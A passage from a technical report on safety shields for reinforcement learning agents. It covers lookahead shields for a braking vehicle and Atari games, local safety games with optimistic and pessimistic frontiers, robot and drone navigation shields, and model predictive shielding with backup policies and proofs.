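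So the shield gets exactly $H$ steps' notice, and returning control to the agent can waste most of it. With $H=4$, nothing passes the shield's check at (9, 5). An agent that keeps its speed from there crashes after two steps at speed 5. On the remembered path, the vehicle brakes through (5, 4), (2, 3) and (0, 2). If it brakes once more, it crashes at speed 1, four steps after (9, 5). The path has no action for that final step, so the designer has to supply a rule for it.

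For $H=3$, where the shield runs out of passing actions at (5, 4), the outcomes compare as follows.

| Rule | Steps to the crash | Speed at the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Return control to an agent that always accelerates | 2 | 5 |
| Take a least risky action, with ties broken arbitrarily | 2 or 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Follow the last safe path, then brake | 3 | 1 |
| Stop as fast as possible | 3 | 1 |

The notice doesn't help the vehicle avoid the crash within the model, but the real world may offer options that the model lacks, such as alerting a human driver or sounding a horn. If the environment can respond in several ways, the shield has to store a strategy instead of a single path, and the violation may never happen, because the environment need not respond in the worst way. The shield should then repeat the check at every step and return control to the agent once some action passes. In a deterministic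 environment no action will pass, since every step brings the violation closer.

The last option is to stop, which in the braking example is the same as following the remembered path. Stopping appeals because it needs no search. Könighofer and colleagues rely on a similar option when the safety analysis has not finished in time, and they recommend their shield only where the agent can then do something harmless, such as wait.

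But a moving object can still hit a stationary robot. Fraichard describes automated vehicles in warehouses and ports that brake when they detect an unexpected object but ignore the object's movement, so collisions happen. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2011), in *Relaxing the Inevitable Collision State Concept*, accept this risk for robots that can see only part of an unknown, changing environment. They settle for avoiding states from which the robot can't stop before a collision, so that if a collision happens, the robot is at least standing still.

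*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) points out that this standard, known as passive safety, still lets a robot stop where an approaching vehicle cannot avoid it. The robot is stationary when the crash happens, but it has put the other vehicle in a dead end. Stopping can also come too late. At (5, 4) the vehicle is already too close to the wall to stop, so a shield that relies on stopping has to check before allowing each action that the vehicle will still be able to stop, rather than waiting until every action has failed.

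## A lookahead shield for Atari agents

Atari games suit plain lookahead unusually well because the program that runs a game is also an exact model of it. In 2021, Giacobbe and colleagues used this to test how much safety a few steps of lookahead add to trained agents, with a method they called a bounded-prescience shield. Like any plain lookahead shield, it can still let an agent into a dead end, and the results give some idea of how much that matters.

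### Rewinding the game

The agents played games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, through the Arcade Learning Environment. This software gives an agent the screen and the score and passes its joystick moves to Stella, a program that imitates the console's hardware. The rules of each game are hidden inside Stella, but the shield only needs Stella to be able to save its state and return to it later.

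Each game is deterministic apart from how it starts. The trained agents were deterministic too, so each starting state led to exactly one run. The game ran for a varying number of frames before the agent took control, which gave 30 starting states. Playing one game to the end from each state checked a safety property without sampling error. If no unsafe state came up, the agent was safe from all 30 starts, but not necessarily from others.

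### Labelling unsafe states

The emulator doesn't identify unsafe states, so for each safety property the authors wrote a labelling function that marks states as safe or unsafe. The full paper lists 43 properties for 30 games, while the extended abstract gives 42 properties for 31 games. A labelling function could in principle read the console's memory, but the authors found it hard to interpret even for simple properties. They used the history of actions, the screen images, the number of lives and the rewards instead.

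States are easiest to label using the life counter. For the property "don't die", a state is unsafe if the counter is lower than it was one step earlier. Programs can still read this counter directly through the Arcade Learning Environment, according to the current documentation from its maintainer, the Farama Foundation.

Other labels use the score. In Boxing, the agent loses points only when the opponent hits it, and 100 hits knock it out. The labelling function therefore adds up the negative rewards and marks a state as unsafe when the total reaches −100.

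Some events can't be clearly identified from either number. In Assault, overheating brings the same penalty as any other death, so the two can't be told apart using the life counter. The labelling function for `Assault:overheat` has to check for pixels of particular colours at particular places on the screen. The authors report that such labels took by far the most work and were the most prone to mistakes.

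A label that depends on the past also complicates the rewinding. Suppose the opponent in Boxing has landed 98 hits, and the shield tries an action that leads to two more. Before trying another action, the shield has to reset the hit count to 98 as well as rewind the emulator. Otherwise it would label the next path unsafe because of hits simulated on the first.

The authors call a property shallow if they expect 10 frames of foresight or fewer (a sixth of a second at the console's 60 frames per second) to be enough to avoid a violation. `Assault:overheat` is an example. They call a property minimal if an agent has to satisfy it to reach 10% of a human player's performance. The extended abstract instead calls a property minimal if agents that act at random satisfy it more than half the time.

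The property `Bowling:no-hit`, which an agent violates by missing all the pins, is minimal but not shallow. Even a poor player sometimes hits a pin, but a shield would need to look hundreds of frames ahead to prevent a miss, because the ball takes a long time to reach the pins.

Properties like this one are as much about making progress as avoiding harm. In Breakout, for example, the ball does not move until the player serves it, so an agent that never serves will never lose a life and would count as perfectly safe if "don't die" were the only property.

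### How safe the agents were on their own

Testing seven trained agents on all 43 properties gave 301 agent-property pairs. In 72 of these pairs (24%), the agent was safe in all 30 runs. Twenty-four properties were violated by every agent, and only four were satisfied by every agent, three of them minimal.

Some agents failed properties that look trivial. Giacobbe and colleagues note that a few agents satisfied "don't die" in some games, while many broke shallow rules such as "don't walk out of bounds". Two agents trained with the same algorithm, deep Q-network (DQN), but different software also differed noticeably. DQN trains a neural network to estimate the return of each action. Giacobbe and colleagues concluded that an agent's safety depends on details that nobody understands well.

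In most pairs, either all 30 runs were safe or none were. The paper takes this as a sign that its properties are robust to the randomness in the start. But waiting for up to half a second may change most games very little, in which case the 30 runs are more like one run repeated 30 times than 30 separate tests.

The measure is also harsh, since a single violation makes a whole run unsafe, however long the game lasts. This may explain the odd statement in the paper's conclusion that most agents satisfy most of the properties most of the time. That can't be true of whole runs, because no agent was safe in even half of them, but it could be true of individual moments in a game.

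The share of safe runs and the reward had a correlation of 0.69, probably because agents that play well tend to both stay safe and score well. Making an agent safer seems to add little to its score, since the shielded agents earned only slightly more on average. The authors suggest that this small gain also explains why training doesn't remove the violations, since an agent that learns from reward has little to gain by avoiding them.

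### How the shield picks an action

The simplest way to check an action would be to play out every sequence of moves that could follow it. The shield avoids most of this work by guessing that the agent is already safe. At each decision it does the following:

1. It saves the state of the emulator and lets the agent play on for H steps.
2. If no unsafe state comes up, it restores the saved state and lets the agent's action through.
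3. If one does come up, it goes back and tries other moves, looking for a safe path that starts with the same action.
4. If there is no such path, it turns to the action that the agent likes next best, and so on down the list.
5. If no action starts a safe path, it lets the agent do what it originally wanted.

The fourth step needs a ranking of the actions, which the agents in the study already had. A DQN agent, for instance, scores every action and picks the one with the highest score. The shield can therefore correct the agent's move while staying as close as possible to its ranking.

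The braking vehicle shows how these steps work together. In this example, $H=3$ and the agent always prefers accelerating to keeping its speed, and keeping its speed to braking. It starts at (14, 4), a gap of 14 and a speed of 4, which leaves plenty of room to stop.

Without the shield, the agent would pass through (9, 5) and (4, 5) and hit the wall on the third step. The shield undoes the last move and tries braking at (4, 5), which leads to (0, 4). The vehicle is now touching the wall at speed 4, but it hasn't crashed within three steps, so the shield lets the agent accelerate.

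At (9, 5) the agent selects full speed, which would take it to (4, 5) again. The shield has already found that only braking avoids an immediate crash there, and braking leads to (0, 4). It now checks one step further and finds that every action from (0, 4) hits the wall, so it rejects full speed. Accelerating at top speed has the same effect as keeping the speed, so only braking is left. The shield allows braking because the path (5, 4), (2, 3), (0, 2) is safe for three steps.

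At (5, 4) no action passes the shield's check, and the shield lets the agent accelerate into the wall. The agent could have avoided the crash only at (14, 4), where a shield with $H=5$ would have blocked the acceleration.

The shield also saves work in a second way: it stores the unsafe paths it finds and reuses them in later decisions, as it did with (4, 5). This is sound because the game is deterministic. If a series of moves ends in a violation, the remaining moves still lead to that violation after the agent has made the first one.

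### One safe path or all of them

In the paper's introduction and the extended abstract, the shield picks an action only if *all* the paths that follow it are safe, but the formal definition requires only that *some* path be safe. This is H-safety as defined earlier for a deterministic environment.

The difference matters because the stricter rule can forbid every action, as it did for the vehicle parked near the wall. The Atari shield would then have to let the agent take any action.

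The authors probably used the formal definition. They describe a shield that first simulates the agent's own choices and stops searching if these are safe. That shortcut works only if one safe path is enough, because the stricter rule would require the shield to examine all the others. Their conference poster also says that the shield changes an action only if it "unavoidably" leads to an unsafe state.

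There is a smaller ambiguity in the horizon. The formal definition counts states instead of actions, but the algorithm's description says the shield simulates H steps. The experiments below used a bound of 5, so their horizon is either 4 or 5 in this report's terms.

### Results with a bound of 5

The authors added the shield to two of the agents, DQN and IQN, without further training. IQN (implicit quantile network) is a later method that estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. Before shielding, IQN had the most safe runs of any agent.

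With the shield, both agents satisfied all the shallow properties in every run. The poster gives figures for four of these properties, averaged over all the agents shielded for the shorter version of the study.

| Shallow property | Safe runs without the shield | Safe runs with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| `Assault:overheat` | 86% | 100% |
| `Seaquest:early-surface` | 40% | 100% |
| `DoubleDunk:out-of-bounds` | 20% | 100% |
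| `Gravitar:fuel` | 5% | 100% |

These are large gains for such a short lookahead. They also show that the agents had a safe move available and didn't take it, since the shield can only choose among moves the agents could have made.

The shield also helped with some of the difficult properties. According to the extended abstract, the original agent already satisfied these properties in most of its runs. The shield therefore only had to prevent occasional violations.

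The shield made no difference for most of the other properties. With or without it, 26 of the 43 properties had no safe runs with DQN, and 21 had none with IQN.

Dead ends probably account for a good part of this. With this horizon, the shield is guaranteed to keep an agent out of a dead end only if the dead end is at most 3 or 4 steps deep. Many ways of losing a life take more steps than that.

Labelling states by the life counter can make a dead end deeper than it looks. If a game shows an explosion for 60 frames before it takes away a life, nothing the agent does during those frames can save it, so the moment of impact is already a dead end about 60 frames deep. A shield that looks only a few steps ahead reaches the explosion but not the lost life, so it classifies the impact as safe. Labelling the impact itself would remove this delay, but someone would have to write a rule that detects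 it from the pixels.

The figures may also understate the improvement. If the shield reduced deaths in a game from ten to one, the run would still count as unsafe. The number of violations per game would show such a gain, but the paper reports only the share of runs with no violations.

### The cost of looking further

A longer horizon would catch deeper dead ends, and the authors measured what it would cost. The computing time grew exponentially with the bound.

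The reason is the number of paths. The console's joystick and button allow 18 actions. If a game uses all of them, there are up to $18^5$, or about 1.9 million, sequences of 5 actions, and about 3.6 trillion sequences of 10. `Bowling:no-hit` involves hundreds of frames, and even a choice between two actions at each of 300 frames gives about $10^{90}$ sequences.

The shield seldom has to try every path. As long as the agent's own path is safe, a check takes only H steps of simulation, and the authors found that unsafe states were rare enough that the shield could quickly find a safe path from most states. A check takes the most computation when the agent is in danger and the shield has to block an action, because it can do so only after every path that begins with that action has failed.

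In an emulator this does no harm, since the game can wait until the shield has finished.

### What the emulator makes easy

The Atari shield also has access to its environment that few other shields could have. Stella gives it the exact current state, including anything that isn't on the screen, and can restore that state without error as often as necessary. Later Atari shields, such as the one by Goodall and Belardinelli, don't need to rewind the game because they search in a learned model of it.

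The shield is also limited by its labels, which took work to create for each game. Any error in a label carries over to the shield. For example, if a labelling function misses overheating when another object covers the gauge, the shield will let the agent overheat, and the evaluation will count the run as safe because it uses the same label.

The assumption that the game is deterministic is the easiest to test, because researchers often add randomness to Atari games. A common method, called sticky actions, imitates the imperfect timing of a human player. On every frame, there is some chance, often 25%, that the emulator ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. The documentation of Gym, a widely used collection of training environments, lists 25% as the default for the newer version of the game Amidar.

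Sticky actions would break the shield's guarantee, because the safe path it finds assumes every action takes effect. An ignored attempt to brake can make a crash unavoidable, just as the wet road did earlier. A shield that restored the emulator's random number generator along with the rest of its state could predict which actions would fail. That would bring the guarantee back, but only by using information about the future that no real system has.

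The alternative is to allow for every possible repeat, as the worst-case definition of H-safety does. This is very strict. An action passes only if the agent would stay safe with the joystick held in its old position for H steps, and also with it held in the new one, because the emulator might repeat either action for the whole lookahead. If holding the old position leads to a violation within H steps, no action can pass. The two conditions are also sufficient, because the agent can keep requesting whichever action takes effect at the first step, and repeats then change nothing.

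For a vehicle that has been keeping its speed at 3, this means that with $H=5$ every action fails unless the gap is at least 15, although the vehicle needs a gap of only 3 to stop. The required gap grows with the horizon, reaching 30 at $H=10$.

Most of that caution is about events that almost never happen. If each repeat has a 25% chance, five in a row happen about once in 1,000 tries and ten in a row about once in a million. A shield for a game with sticky actions would do better to estimate the probability of a violation and allow an action if it is low enough.

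With random frame skipping, the emulator holds each action for 3, 4 or 5 frames with equal probability. This is easier to handle in the worst case because the agent always regains control within 5 frames. But each action has three possible outcomes instead of one, which multiplies the maximum number of paths by $3^5$, or 243, for a lookahead of 5 steps. One safe run of the agent's own choices also no longer proves that the action is safe, so the shield can't use the shortcut that takes the least computation.

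## Solving a small safety game around the current state

The Atari shield tries one path at a time. If the environment can respond in several ways, a shield needs a strategy instead of a path. It can find a strategy by solving only the part of the safety game around the current state.

To build this part, the shield starts from the current state and adds every state that could follow from any action. It then does the same from each new safe state, for $H$ rounds in total. It stores each state only once, which saves a lot of work because many action sequences lead to the same state. Over 10 steps, the braking vehicle has $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible action sequences. But it covers between 0 and 50 units and ends at one of 6 speeds, so it can end in at most 51 × 6 = 306 states.

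The resulting fragment contains explored states, which the shield reached in fewer than $H$ steps and whose outcomes are known, and frontier states, which it first reached at step $H$. The lookahead doesn't show which frontier states are dead ends, so solving the game requires an assumption about them. An optimistic shield treats every safe frontier state as won, and a pessimistic shield treats every frontier state as lost.

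### A graph with eight states

Suppose a robot is at A in the following graph, where X is the only unsafe state.

| State | What can follow |
|---|---|
| A | B, C, D or G, as the robot chooses |
| B | A or B, as the robot chooses |
| C | E |
| D | F |
| E | X |
| F | F |
| G | B or X, as the environment chooses |

With $H=2$, the shield explores A, B, C, D and G, and its frontier contains E and F. The shield also reaches X, which it identifies as unsafe.

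The optimistic shield removes only G, because the environment can choose X there. The pessimistic shield also removes C and D, because they lead only to the frontier. A and B remain because the robot can wait at B indefinitely.

| Move from A to | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield | Global shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| C | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| D | allowed | blocked | allowed |
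| G | blocked | blocked | blocked |

The optimistic shield wrongly treats C as safe, although the robot will reach X two steps after C. The pessimistic shield wrongly treats D as unsafe because it hasn't explored what follows F, where the robot could stay forever. With $H=3$, the shield also explores E and F, and both treatments agree with the global shield.

A shield can also solve the game twice, first assuming that everything beyond the frontier is lost and then assuming that it is won. *Exploration Policies for On-the-Fly Controller Synthesis* (Delgado, Sánchez Sorondo and colleagues, 2022) does this to compute controllers while generating only part of a large model. A state is winning if the controller wins under the first assumption, losing if it loses under the second, and undecided otherwise. Here B is winning, G is losing, and C and D are undecided. More exploration can settle an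 undecided state but can't change the result for a winning or losing one.

*An Iterative Abstraction Algorithm for Reactive Correct-by-Construction Controller Synthesis* (2015) uses the same three categories for continuous systems, with "maybe" in place of "undecided". It replaces the continuous model with two finite ones, one pessimistic and one optimistic.

### What the optimistic game proves

To win the optimistic game, the agent must avoid unsafe states either forever or until it reaches the frontier, which takes at least $H$ steps. Every action that passes is therefore $H$-safe.

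To get exactly the plain $H$-step shield, the designer has to label each state with the step at which the agent reaches it, so that the same state at two different steps counts as two states. Without these labels, solving the game can uncover dangers more than $H$ steps away. Suppose a robot can step onto any of the four squares of a conveyor belt that ends in acid. With $H=2$, the fragment contains all four squares and the acid. Without labels, the shield blocks even the first square, because the belt leads from there to the acid, although the robot would reach the acid only on its fifth step. Such extra blocks are always justified, because the optimistic assumption can only make an action look safer than it is.

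*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) labels the states in this way. Each shield covers the next $k$ steps for one agent or a group of nearby agents. When a shield expires or an agent tries to leave it, the algorithm computes a new one. In simulations with a known model and up to 12 agents, the shielded agents never collided. In one task with 12 agents, a learning method that penalised collisions but used no shield averaged about 38 collisions.

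The paper claims that the agents are safe at every step, but its proof doesn't show that the next game will be winnable when a shield expires. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) also notes that a $k$-step lookahead doesn't guarantee safety at all times. The good results may be partly due to the agents' strong brakes. When agents can stop quickly, a violation that has become unavoidable tends to be only a few steps away, so a short lookahead can detect it.

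### What the pessimistic game proves

The pessimistic shield uses the same removal procedure as the global shield, but starts with only the explored safe states. Let $K$ be the set that remains when a round removes nothing more. The shield allows an action if all its outcomes lie in $K$, that is, if $T(s,a) \subseteq K$. This gives a lasting guarantee:

> If the current state is in $K$, the shield can keep the agent in $K$, and therefore safe, forever.

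As with the winning region, every state in $K$ is safe and has an action whose outcomes all lie in $K$. The shield found all of these outcomes when it explored the states in $K$. So once the agent is in $K$, the shield always has an action to allow, and every action it allows keeps the agent in $K$.

The proof assumes nothing about the states beyond the frontier and shows that $K$ lies inside the winning region, so the pessimistic shield never allows an action that the global shield blocks. $K$ also includes every state from which the agent can safely stay among the explored states forever.

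This version would not work with step labels. If each state carried a step number, the agent could never return to an earlier state, so every play would end at the frontier and the shield would block every action.

### The price of pessimism

On an open road, the braking vehicle can stay in a fixed set of states only by stopping, so the pessimistic shield must explore a state where the vehicle is stationary. At speed 4 with 1,000 units of free road, the vehicle needs four steps to stop. With $H=4$, it stops on the frontier, and the shield blocks every action, including braking. With $H=5$, the shield allows braking but not staying at speed 4. Accelerating to speed 5 takes one step and stopping takes five more, so the shield allows acceleration only when $H$ is at least 7.

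The horizon in effect limits the speed to $H-2$, however far away the wall is. The plain H-step shield allows all three actions at any of these horizons. It agrees with the global shield from $H=5$ onward, and the pessimistic shield does from $H=7$ onward.

The difference can be much larger for a system that can't stop. An aeroplane has to keep moving, so $K$ might have to contain a complete circuit. If the circuit takes 40 steps, the shield needs a horizon of at least 40 to find it.

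Exploring more states can enlarge $K$ and never shrinks it, and the shield doesn't have to explore equally far in every direction. At A, it only needs to look beyond E and F. A tool described in *Practical Synthesis of Reactive Systems from LTL Specifications via Parity Games* (2019) takes this approach to a more general kind of game. It first checks whether the controller wins if the boundary counts as lost. If not, it checks whether the environment wins if the boundary counts as won for the controller. If neither wins, the tool extends the game and tries again.

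The order of exploration affects how long the game takes to solve, but it can't make the verdict wrong. *Graph Contextual Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Directed Controller Synthesis* (2025) states the problem as choosing the next transition so that the search finds a solution after exploring as few transitions as possible. Delgado and colleagues trained a neural network on small problems to make this choice. On larger problems, it did better overall than the best hand-designed rule.

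### A robot that fences off what it can't see

A robot in an unknown place has a frontier even if its computer is fast, because its sensors have limited range. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) designed a shield for this case in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*. They note that a shield with a fixed lookahead horizon, such as the one for Snake, could also be used here, but its guarantee would end at that horizon.

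The robot sees obstacles in a square window centred on itself. The shield surrounds this window with an artificial fence and treats the fence as unsafe, so it looks for a strategy that avoids every visible obstacle forever without leaving the window. This is the pessimistic treatment of the frontier, applied to a limit in space instead of time.

The safety specification changes whenever the robot sees a new obstacle. Corsi and colleagues call it *parametric* because they know all its possible parts in advance but not which will apply. They divide the window into cells, and each part requires the robot to avoid one cell and the fence. With 400 cells, there are $2^{400}$ possible combinations of obstacles, too many to prepare a shield for each. They instead prepare one shield per cell and combine these while the robot is moving.

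To combine the shields, the algorithm first keeps only the actions that the shield for every occupied cell allows. This may leave a state with no action. Suppose a robot that can't stop approaches two pillars. The shield for the left pillar allows only a right turn, and the shield for the right pillar allows only a left turn. The algorithm therefore runs the removal procedure on what is left.

The prepared shields have already ruled out many actions, so the procedure has less to do than if it started from scratch. It also keeps every safe strategy. A strategy that avoids both pillars avoids each one, so both shields allow its actions.

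Corsi and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a robot with a position, a heading and small random disturbances. A learned controller steered the robot towards a goal using the whole map, while the shield used only the part within 1 unit of the robot in each direction. The preparation took a few minutes on a personal computer, and longer with smaller cells.

| Cell width | Time to build the model | Time to prepare the shields |
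|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

A purely online shield prepares nothing in advance and solves the whole game for the window at every step. Over 70 random navigation tasks for each cell width, the combined shield was almost always faster than the purely online one, and up to five times faster with the smallest cells. On average, the combined shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step.

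That is still slow for this robot, whose model advances in steps of 0.1 seconds. A simulation can pause while the shield computes, but a real robot would have to use longer time steps or find a way to wait safely.

The paper reports a safety rate of 100% and calls this unsurprising, because the shields are correct by construction. The figure is a useful check on the software, but it is weak evidence about the safety of a real robot whose movements differ from the model. The robot also sometimes got stuck. The paper doesn't analyse why, but a shield that treats everything out of sight as unsafe could easily contribute.

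### Handing over to the next shield

A pessimistic shield could solve one local game and keep the agent in $K$ forever, but the agent would never get anywhere new. To make progress, the shield has to solve a new game as the agent moves, and the new $K$ may not contain the agent's current state. Corsi and colleagues call this the safe handover problem.

For example, suppose a robot can't stop and needs the whole width of its window to drive in a circle. At first the window is clear, so the shield finds a safe circle and lets the robot move to the right. The window moves with the robot. A strip on the left is now outside the fence, and a new strip on the right contains an obstacle. The window no longer has room for a circle, so the new shield finds no safe action.

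The strip on the left is still free, though, and the old shield still includes a circle that uses it. Corsi and colleagues therefore keep the old shield until a new one covers the robot's current state. At every step, the algorithm computes a shield for the new window, and if that shield doesn't cover the current state, the old shield picks the action using the robot's position in the old window.

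They prove that the robot then always has a safe action. If the handover succeeds, the new shield covers the current state and so has an action for it. If the handover fails, the robot is still in the old shield's $K$, because the last action kept it there. The proof assumes that all obstacles are stationary, including those out of sight. If someone pushes a trolley into the strip on the left, the old shield may steer the robot into the trolley.

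With stationary obstacles, a shield could also avoid failed handovers altogether by adding the old $K$ to the newly explored states before removing any. Every state in the old $K$ has an action that keeps the agent in the old $K$, so none of these states is removed, and the new $K$ contains the current state. But the game would then be larger than the window, and the shields that Corsi and colleagues prepare cover only the window.

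Systems with several agents face a similar problem. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) divides the space into fixed regions, each with its own shield, and agents change shields at the borders. Xiao and colleagues point out that a shield with no information about the next region may have to block a harmless move into it, which leaves agents waiting at the border. Their shields merge when agents come close together. In their grid worlds, neither method led to collisions, but agents with merging shields reached their targets in fewer steps.

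### A delivery drone that plans one stretch at a time

Gleirscher and Hönnecke (2025), in *A Parametric Model for Near-Optimal Online Synthesis with Robust Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, solve local games for a simulated delivery drone in changing wind. Each game covers a box around the next stretch of the route. The drone has to reach a goal region within $N$ steps without hitting a fixed obstacle, however the wind changes within set limits. If a win isn't yet guaranteed, the algorithm can enlarge the box and try again.

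This is pessimistic too, because a drone that hasn't reached the goal by the last step has lost. But winning one game guarantees safety only until the drone reaches the goal region. It may not be able to stay there, so the next game must be winnable from that region. A companion paper, *Solvability of Approximate Reach-Avoid Games* (Gleirscher, 2025), gives conditions under which the whole chain of games succeeds. Among other things, the obstacles must leave a wide enough corridor along the entire route, and the drone's controls must be strong enough to counter the wind.

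The computation is too slow to run at every step. In a simulated neighbourhood with several streets, games had up to 172 million states and took up to 51 minutes to solve. Gleirscher and Hönnecke suggest computing the controller for the next stretch before the drone gets there, or while it hovers at a waypoint. A waypoint where the drone can hover indefinitely is a safe set that the designer supplies by hand, so the drone can wait there until the next game is solved.

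## Backup policies and terminal safe sets

A drone can hover at a waypoint for as long as necessary, so a shield only has to look far enough ahead to check that the drone can get there safely. The hovering drone is in a terminal safe set, a set of safe states in which a known policy can keep the system forever. If the shield checks at every step that the drone can still safely reach such a set, the drone stays safe indefinitely, and there is no need to solve a safety game.

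The check uses a backup policy, which brings the system into the terminal safe set and keeps it there. Bastani (2019) built a shield this way for deterministic environments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*. The designer supplies an exact model, a backup policy and a terminal safe set. The agent can be anything, including an unanalysed neural network.

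### How the check works

At each step, a model predictive shield does the following:

1. It simulates the action that the agent has chosen.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for the $H-1$ steps that remain.
3. If every state on the way is safe and the path ends in the terminal safe set, it lets the agent's action through.
4. Otherwise, it executes the backup policy's action for the current state.

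The shield repeats this check at every step, so the backup policy often doesn't run to completion. In Bastani's example, the backup policy brings a running robot to a standstill. The shield may slow the robot down and return control to the agent long before the robot stops.

A state is *recoverable* if the backup policy safely reaches the terminal safe set from it within those $H-1$ steps. An action passes if it leads to a recoverable state. (Bastani's horizon $N$ equals $H$ here because it counts the states checked, starting with the one that results from the agent's action.) The shield simulates only one path, so a horizon of 100 takes 100 simulation steps regardless of how many actions the agent has.

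Bastani splits the backup policy into two parts. The first takes over inside the terminal safe set and must be proven to keep the system safe there. The second, the recovery policy, tries to bring the system into the set and needs no proof. It can be any policy, even another neural network, because the simulation shows whether it reaches the set from the state in question. A poor recovery policy makes fewer states recoverable, but it can't make the shield unsafe.

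### The braking vehicle with a backup policy

For the braking vehicle, the backup policy is to brake at every step, and the terminal safe set contains all states in which the vehicle has stopped without crashing. With $H=3$, two braking steps follow the tested action and must bring the vehicle to rest, so its speed after that action can be at most 2.

The table shows what happens if the vehicle starts at rest, 10 units from the wall, and the agent tries to accelerate at every step.

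| State | Accelerating leads to | Two steps of braking from there | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (9, 1) | (9, 0), (9, 0) | accelerate |
| (9, 1) | (7, 2) | (6, 1), (6, 0) | accelerate |
| (7, 2) | (4, 3) | (2, 2), (1, 1), still moving | brake |
| (6, 1) | (4, 2) | (3, 1), (3, 0) | accelerate |
| (4, 2) | (1, 3) | crash | brake |
| (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 1), (0, 0) | accelerate |
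| (1, 2) | crash | – | brake |
| (0, 1) | crash | – | brake |
| (0, 0) | crash | – | brake |

The vehicle ends up at rest against the wall. At (7, 2) the shield brakes, although the vehicle could have accelerated and still stopped in time. Stopping would have taken three steps of braking, one more than the horizon allows. The horizon therefore limits the speed to 2, even if the wall is 1,000 units away.

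A larger terminal safe set raises the speed limit. Suppose the set contains every safe state with a speed of at most 1. This is a valid choice because a vehicle that brakes from speed 1 stops without moving any farther. Two steps of braking now only need to reduce the speed to 1, so with $H=3$ the vehicle can travel at speeds up to 3.

In general, a horizon of $H$ limits the speed to $H-1$ when the terminal safe set is "stopped" and to $H$ when it is "speed at most 1". The pessimistic shield allows speeds only up to $H-2$.

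A longer horizon adds recoverable states and never removes any, so a shield with a backup policy becomes more permissive as $H$ grows, while a plain lookahead shield becomes stricter. With $H=5$ and the set "speed at most 1", the shield with a backup policy allows exactly the same actions as the global shield, and so does a plain lookahead shield with $H=5$. With $H=3$, which is too short, the plain shield lets the vehicle crash, whereas the shield with a backup policy makes it drive slowly.

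### Why the next check can always succeed

The guarantee depends on the following claim:

> If the current state is recoverable, the next state is recoverable too, whatever action the agent chooses.

Every recoverable state is safe, so an agent that starts in one stays safe forever. To prove this, let $S_f$ be the terminal safe set and $b(s)$ the backup policy's action in state $s$. Suppose the current state $s$ is recoverable.

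If the agent's action passes the check, it leads to a recoverable state by definition.

If it fails, the shield executes $b(s)$. Because $s$ is recoverable, the backup policy has a plan that starts there:

$$p_0 = s, \quad p_1, \quad \dots, \quad p_{H-1}, \qquad \text{where } p_{i+1} = f(p_i, b(p_i)).$$

All of these states are safe, and $p_{H-1}$ lies in $S_f$. (If the plan reaches $S_f$ earlier, the backup policy keeps the system there, so $p_{H-1}$ still lies in $S_f$.) After one step of the plan, the system is in $p_1$. The rest of the plan, from $p_1$ to $p_{H-1}$, is one step too short to serve as a new plan, so we extend it by one more step of the backup policy:

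$$p_H = f(p_{H-1}, b(p_{H-1})).$$

Since $p_{H-1}$ lies in $S_f$ and the backup policy keeps the state in $S_f$, the new state $p_H$ also lies in $S_f$ and is therefore safe. The states $p_1, \dots, p_H$ thus form a complete plan from $p_1$, so $p_1$ is recoverable, as claimed.

For example, the vehicle in the table brakes at (7, 2) because accelerating fails the check. Its old plan was (7, 2), (6, 1), (6, 0). At (6, 1), the rest of that plan is (6, 1), (6, 0), and the extension keeps the vehicle parked at (6, 0).

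The proof gives recursive feasibility, because in a recoverable state the backup policy's own action always passes. The shield never has to decide what to do after blocking every action. It also shows that no recoverable state is a dead end. If $R$ is the set of recoverable states, then

$$R \subseteq W \subseteq W_{H-1}.$$

An action that leads into $R$ is certain to keep the agent out of dead ends, and one that leads outside $W_{H-1}$ is certain to put it in one. If an action leads to a state inside $W_{H-1}$ but outside $R$, a lookahead of $H$ steps with this backup policy can't determine whether the action avoids dead ends.

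### How each premise can fail

The proof assumes that the run starts in a recoverable state. With $H=3$ and the terminal set "stopped", neither (14, 5) nor (9, 5) is recoverable, because the vehicle is too fast to stop within the horizon. No action passes in either state, and the shield brakes in both. From (14, 5) the vehicle stops 4 units before the wall, but from (9, 5) it crashes. Bastani rules out such starts by requiring every run to begin in the terminal safe set, for example with the robot at rest. A figure in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) shows the same contrast for a pole balanced on a cart. Two runs start within the permitted limits but outside the invariant set, and the backup policy rescues only one of them.

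The backup policy must also be able to keep the system in the terminal set. Suppose a designer counts every safe state with a speed of at most 2 as terminal. A vehicle at (9, 4) that keeps its speed reaches (5, 4), and two steps of braking then take it to (0, 2). The check passes because (0, 2) belongs to the set. But (5, 4) is a dead end, and the vehicle cannot stay safe after (0, 2). The mistake is larger if every safe state counts as terminal, because the shield then checks only that the vehicle survives $H$ steps.

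If the model is wrong, the system may not reach $p_1$, as when the vehicle failed to brake on the wet road. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) tested the original method in simulations with small random disturbances and found that the shield made the agent only slightly safer.

Even with an exact model of each step, a shield can miss what happens between steps, such as a robot passing through a thin fence. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) restates the method for continuous time and requires the whole path to be safe, including the stretch before the shield can next intervene.

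The proof also assumes that the backup policy's action depends only on the state. Li and Bastani's backup controller instead plans a reference path when it takes over and then follows it. A new path from $p_1$ might differ from the rest of the old one, so their algorithm keeps track of a backup that is already running and tries to continue it before planning a new path.

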